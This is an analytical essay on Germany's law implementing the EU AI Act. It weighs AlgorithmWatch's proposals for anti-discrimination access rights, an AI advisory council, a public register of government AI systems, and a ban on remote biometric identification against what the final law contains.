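Individuals seldom have the evidence to prove that an AI system discriminates. Article 77 therefore lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights demand the documents that companies and operators must keep about high-risk systems, if the authorities need them for their work. If the documents are not enough, the authorities can request a technical test.

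In both statements Sombetzki warned that these rights depend on cooperation from the market surveillance authorities. She wanted section 9 of the law to name the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency among the bodies that supervisors must involve, since the government had mentioned the agency only in the explanatory notes. She also wanted Germany to add bodies to its official list under Article 77, including the anti-discrimination offices of the states and the federal agency for protecting children in the media.

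The final section 9 names the data protection authorities, the Federal Cartel Office and the future supervisor of cybersecurity in digital products, but not the Anti-Discrimination Agency. This omission matters less because the agency is already on the Article 77 list. Another paragraph requires supervisors and all Article 77 bodies to inform each other of planned measures that affect them both, and BNetzA must forward complaints that fall within such a body's remit.

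### An AI advisory council

In October Sombetzki criticised the ministry draft for leaving civil society out entirely. The government then added a clause requiring a new coordination centre at BNetzA to involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states in an "appropriate, transparent and regular" way. She acknowledged the addition but found it too general. Blinn said that a single hearing a year would satisfy the wording.

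Sombetzki instead proposed an AI advisory council modelled on the DDG's. It would advise BNetzA on how to interpret and enforce the Act and could put questions to the authorities. In March she proposed that it also have the right to see documents such as the final reports from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision. The council would adopt its own rules of procedure without a ministry's approval, commission studies and normally meet in public. It would also need a paid office and expenses for its members, so that small organisations could afford to take part.

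Botta and Blinn also wanted an advisory council, and both cited the DDG as the model. Pawelczyk, speaking for industry, asked for an expert council for business in addition to the general clause. None of them thought the clause was enough, but they disagreed about who should be represented. A council with the DDG's strong civil society presence would not have given companies the formal channel they wanted.

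The law keeps the general clause and creates no council. BNetzA can therefore decide how often to consult civil society and whom to invite, and the clause gives these groups no right to demand information. The government's three-year review must, however, take account of assessments from consumer and civil society organisations.

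## Two rules she wanted added: a public AI register and a ban on biometric identification

The AI Act leaves member states some room to go further than the EU, and Sombetzki wanted Germany to use it to add two rules. One would create a public register of the AI systems that authorities use. The other would ban remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, live or in recordings. She devoted more than two pages of her March 2026 evidence to the register and two paragraphs, just before her conclusion, to the ban.

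### What the EU database will show

Article 71 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a database of high-risk AI systems, originally by 2 August 2026. Companies that provide these systems and public authorities that use them must register them. Sombetzki objects that the database will list only a few of the systems that authorities use and include very little information about each.

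In *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung*, Botta (2025) explains the gaps in the database. It covers eight areas of use, including education, employment, essential public services and policing, but much ordinary administrative work falls outside them. The European Parliament had wanted to add AI that helps officials establish facts and apply the law to individual cases, but the proposal failed. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read.

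An authority's own entry is short. It gives contact details for the authority and the person submitting the information, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the authority's fundamental rights assessment and, if there is one, its data protection assessment. The full fundamental rights assessment goes to the supervisor, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it.

For example, from 2013 the Netherlands used a self-learning algorithm to estimate which recipients of childcare benefits were likely to commit fraud. It treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and led to tens of thousands of repayment demands, most of them unjustified. The public found out only at the end of 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal.

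The same system would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act if a German authority introduced it, because it helps decide who must repay a basic benefit. A parent could find the authority's name in the EU database, with a summary of the expected effects on fundamental rights. The provider's entry would give the system's purpose and briefly describe its inputs and logic, which might well mention nationality. The database would therefore offer somewhat more information than Sombetzki's criticism suggests, although the parent would have to combine two entries to get it.

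Her register would also include the problem the authority wanted to solve, its specific goal, and the legal and ethical requirements for the system, such as fairness and data protection. It would include all effects on fundamental rights and the countermeasures, the system's energy use and emissions, and who was responsible for its design and introduction. A parent could use this to write a much more precise complaint. But an authority that had overlooked the bias, or did not want to disclose it, could leave it out of either list. The parent also could not learn from either list whether the algorithm had scored her own claim.

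Botta expects the EU database to improve transparency considerably, though not to the level of the register the Dutch have since built. Even the database's planned scope was in doubt for a while. According to *Digitaler Omnibus im Kontext Künstlicher Intelligenz gefährdet Verbraucherrechte* (2025), the consumer federation vzbv asked the EU to keep the registration duty for high-risk AI when the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws. A German register with its own legal basis would be less affected by such changes.

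### The register she proposed

Sombetzki wanted a register that was compulsory for federal authorities. BNetzA would run it, and it would connect to the EU database to avoid creating two parallel systems.

*Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland* (Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta, 2025) summarises the results of the project in which AlgorithmWatch and its partners drew up their technical concept for the register. It proposes 27 fields for each system, covering the institution, the system itself and its risks. They include the dates when an authority switched the system on and off, the risks it identified and what it did about them. BNetzA, or whichever authority coordinated the AI Act, would check the entries, ask for corrections and impose sanctions if necessary, which could include fines.

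Sombetzki refers to this work but asks for more. None of the 27 fields covers environmental impact. The policy paper also limits the register to AI as the AI Act defines it, so that entries match the EU database, but she wrote that transparency should apply to all automated decision-making systems in the public sector.

The difference could matter for software that only applies a fixed formula. Botta reads the Act's definition as covering practically every algorithmic system that produces outputs. But the Act's recitals exclude conventional software, so an authority could argue that its formula does not belong in the register. Sombetzki's broader wording would prevent that argument, but the register would have more entries and match the EU database less closely.

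### The legal argument and the Dutch precedent

The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Where the EU has used that power, member states generally may not add rules of their own. Botta argues that this restriction extends only as far as the power itself, and the EU has no general authority over how national administrations work. Germany may therefore pass a law to make its administration more transparent, as long as the law does not obstruct trade or make it harder to comply with the Act.

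Sombetzki adopts this argument and adds that the Netherlands already had a national register, so the Act would have had to say so if the EU had wanted its database to replace that register. The Act's silence is fairly weak evidence of what lawmakers intended, and Botta's point about powers is more convincing. He acknowledged in his article that one colleague is more cautious and another leaves the question open.

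She also argued that the register needs an act of parliament. Under the case law of the Federal Constitutional Court, parliament must decide essential questions itself, especially where they affect fundamental rights, and government AI can affect equality and people's control over their data. She conceded that the constitutional right to information covers only sources that are already public, so nobody could use it to demand a register in court. On her argument, whether Germany should have a compulsory register is therefore a political choice.

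The Bundestag could not have covered the whole country anyway, because it can regulate state authorities only where they carry out federal law. A register for all federal and state authorities would need either a treaty between the federal government and the states or a change to the constitution. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues prefer the constitutional change, because a central supervisor with real powers would otherwise intrude on the states' autonomy. AlgorithmWatch's entry in the official lobbying register, *Einführung eines umfassenden KI-Transparenzregisters* (Lobbyregister, 2024), accordingly lists the constitution as the law affected.

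In March 2026, Sombetzki asked only for a register that the Bundestag could create immediately, covering the federal level and serving as a model for states and municipalities. This was realistic, but the register would have left out most police forces, schools and local welfare offices.

The Dutch created their central register at the end of 2022 in response to the benefits scandal. By 2024 it listed more than 900 algorithms, according to figures Botta cites. Authorities can enter the legal basis, the data used, the advantages and disadvantages they weighed, and how staff check the results. The register is good evidence that a detailed public register is workable, but not that a compulsory one is, because entries were still voluntary when Botta wrote. The Dutch planned to change that. Greek authorities, by contrast, must keep a register but have to produce it only on request.

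### Paperwork, secrecy and the Marktplatz

Germany already has a voluntary list, the "Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten" (marketplace of AI opportunities), which the digital ministry now runs. Botta counted 186 systems on it in 2025 and put the number of AI projects and applications in the federal administration at over 200. The two figures may not be comparable, but they suggest that some entries were missing. Some descriptions also merely repeated the project's title, and the site did not explain its risk ratings. According to Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues, only 48 of the listed applications were in live use in April 2025.

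Sombetzki argued that a voluntary list would always have gaps and that a compulsory register could replace it. In his own evidence to the Bundestag, Botta viewed the Marktplatz more favourably, calling it a foundation that parliament should establish in law and develop considerably. The two proposals are similar in practice, and Botta's might have been easier for the ministry to accept.

A compulsory register would create paperwork, which the policy paper tries to limit by leaving out pilots and research projects, using standard fields and not asking for technical details about training data. Sombetzki went further and claimed that a register would save money. Authorities could find systems that others already use instead of developing their own, and the state could close overlapping databases. Her reasoning is plausible, since Botta blames parallel development for earlier delays in putting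 German public services online. But Sombetzki gives no estimate of the savings or of the register's cost.

Staffing the register would have been particularly difficult. Someone at BNetzA would have to read the free-text answers and press authorities to correct them, and the government had just cut the agency's planned AI staff. Without those checks, a compulsory register could end up with entries as short on detail as those on the Marktplatz.

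Sombetzki does not discuss secrecy in her evidence, but the policy paper does. It accepts that some military and intelligence systems must stay secret but rejects blanket exemptions for policing or border control. An authority would have to justify withholding an entry to the register's supervisor, who would report regularly on such decisions. This seems better than the EU's closed section, which hides harmless and intrusive police systems alike. The supervisor would still have to challenge security agencies about information the public cannot see.

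Parliament did not create the public register. The law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt provides only for a non-public register, which BNetzA keeps for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. The AI Act requires national registration for these systems. The secrecy is understandable, because details about the software that runs a power grid could help an attacker. But citizens cannot learn from this register how authorities make decisions about them.

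### Remote biometric identification

The AI Act prohibits the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. The police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Normally a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. Each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law allowing it.

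Identifying people in recordings is legal under the Act but counts as high-risk. Police looking for a suspect this way generally need approval beforehand or within 48 hours, and they may not search indiscriminately. Member states may make these rules stricter too, and Sombetzki wanted Germany to do so.

She wrote that German law gave law enforcement no basis for remote biometric identification, live or retrospective, and that authorities repeatedly stretched existing powers to justify it. The first claim is too broad, because Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 to allow live face recognition in narrow cases, such as searches for missing people. It is more plausible for federal law, since federal ministries were seeking new powers at the time.

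The interior and justice ministries' drafts for matching faces against internet material contained those powers. One draft's stated purpose was to strengthen digital investigative powers in police work. Such matching would appeal to investigators because someone who appears in no police database may still be in the background of a stranger's holiday photo.

Sombetzki told the Bundestag that the drafts partly contradicted the AI Act's prohibitions. She did not say which ones, but she most likely meant the ban on AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. To find one face among billions of pictures quickly, a computer would normally need to collect the pictures first and store a numerical description of every face. The legality of the drafts therefore depends heavily on whether the police could search without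 such a database, a question AlgorithmWatch had put to an outside expert.

The heading of her request calls for a ban, but the text beneath it is less clear. In it, she criticises the KI-MIG only for failing to spell out the prohibitions already in force. Repeating them would have changed little, because the AI Act applies directly in Germany. A stricter German rule would have had more effect, especially on searches of recordings, which the Act allows.

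Even a strict ban would not have stopped the Bundestag from passing the police drafts later, because it can override one ordinary law with another. But the Bundestag would have had to make an open exception to its own ban, and police could no longer have relied on vague older powers in the meantime.

The published KI-MIG contains no such ban and gives the police no new biometric powers, which would have to come from separate legislation. The drafts of that legislation were still at the ministry stage when Sombetzki gave evidence in March 2026, and the cabinet and parliament had yet to decide on them.

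AlgorithmWatch kept the demand after the Bundestag voted on the KI-MIG. On 1 July 2026, its Lobbyregister entry *Gemeinwohlorientierte und effektive Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung* (2024) still called for a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. The entry does not limit the ban to the police, so it could also cover shops or stadiums. Germany would probably need a different legal argument to include them, because the AI Act's clauses on stricter national rules mainly concern law enforcement.
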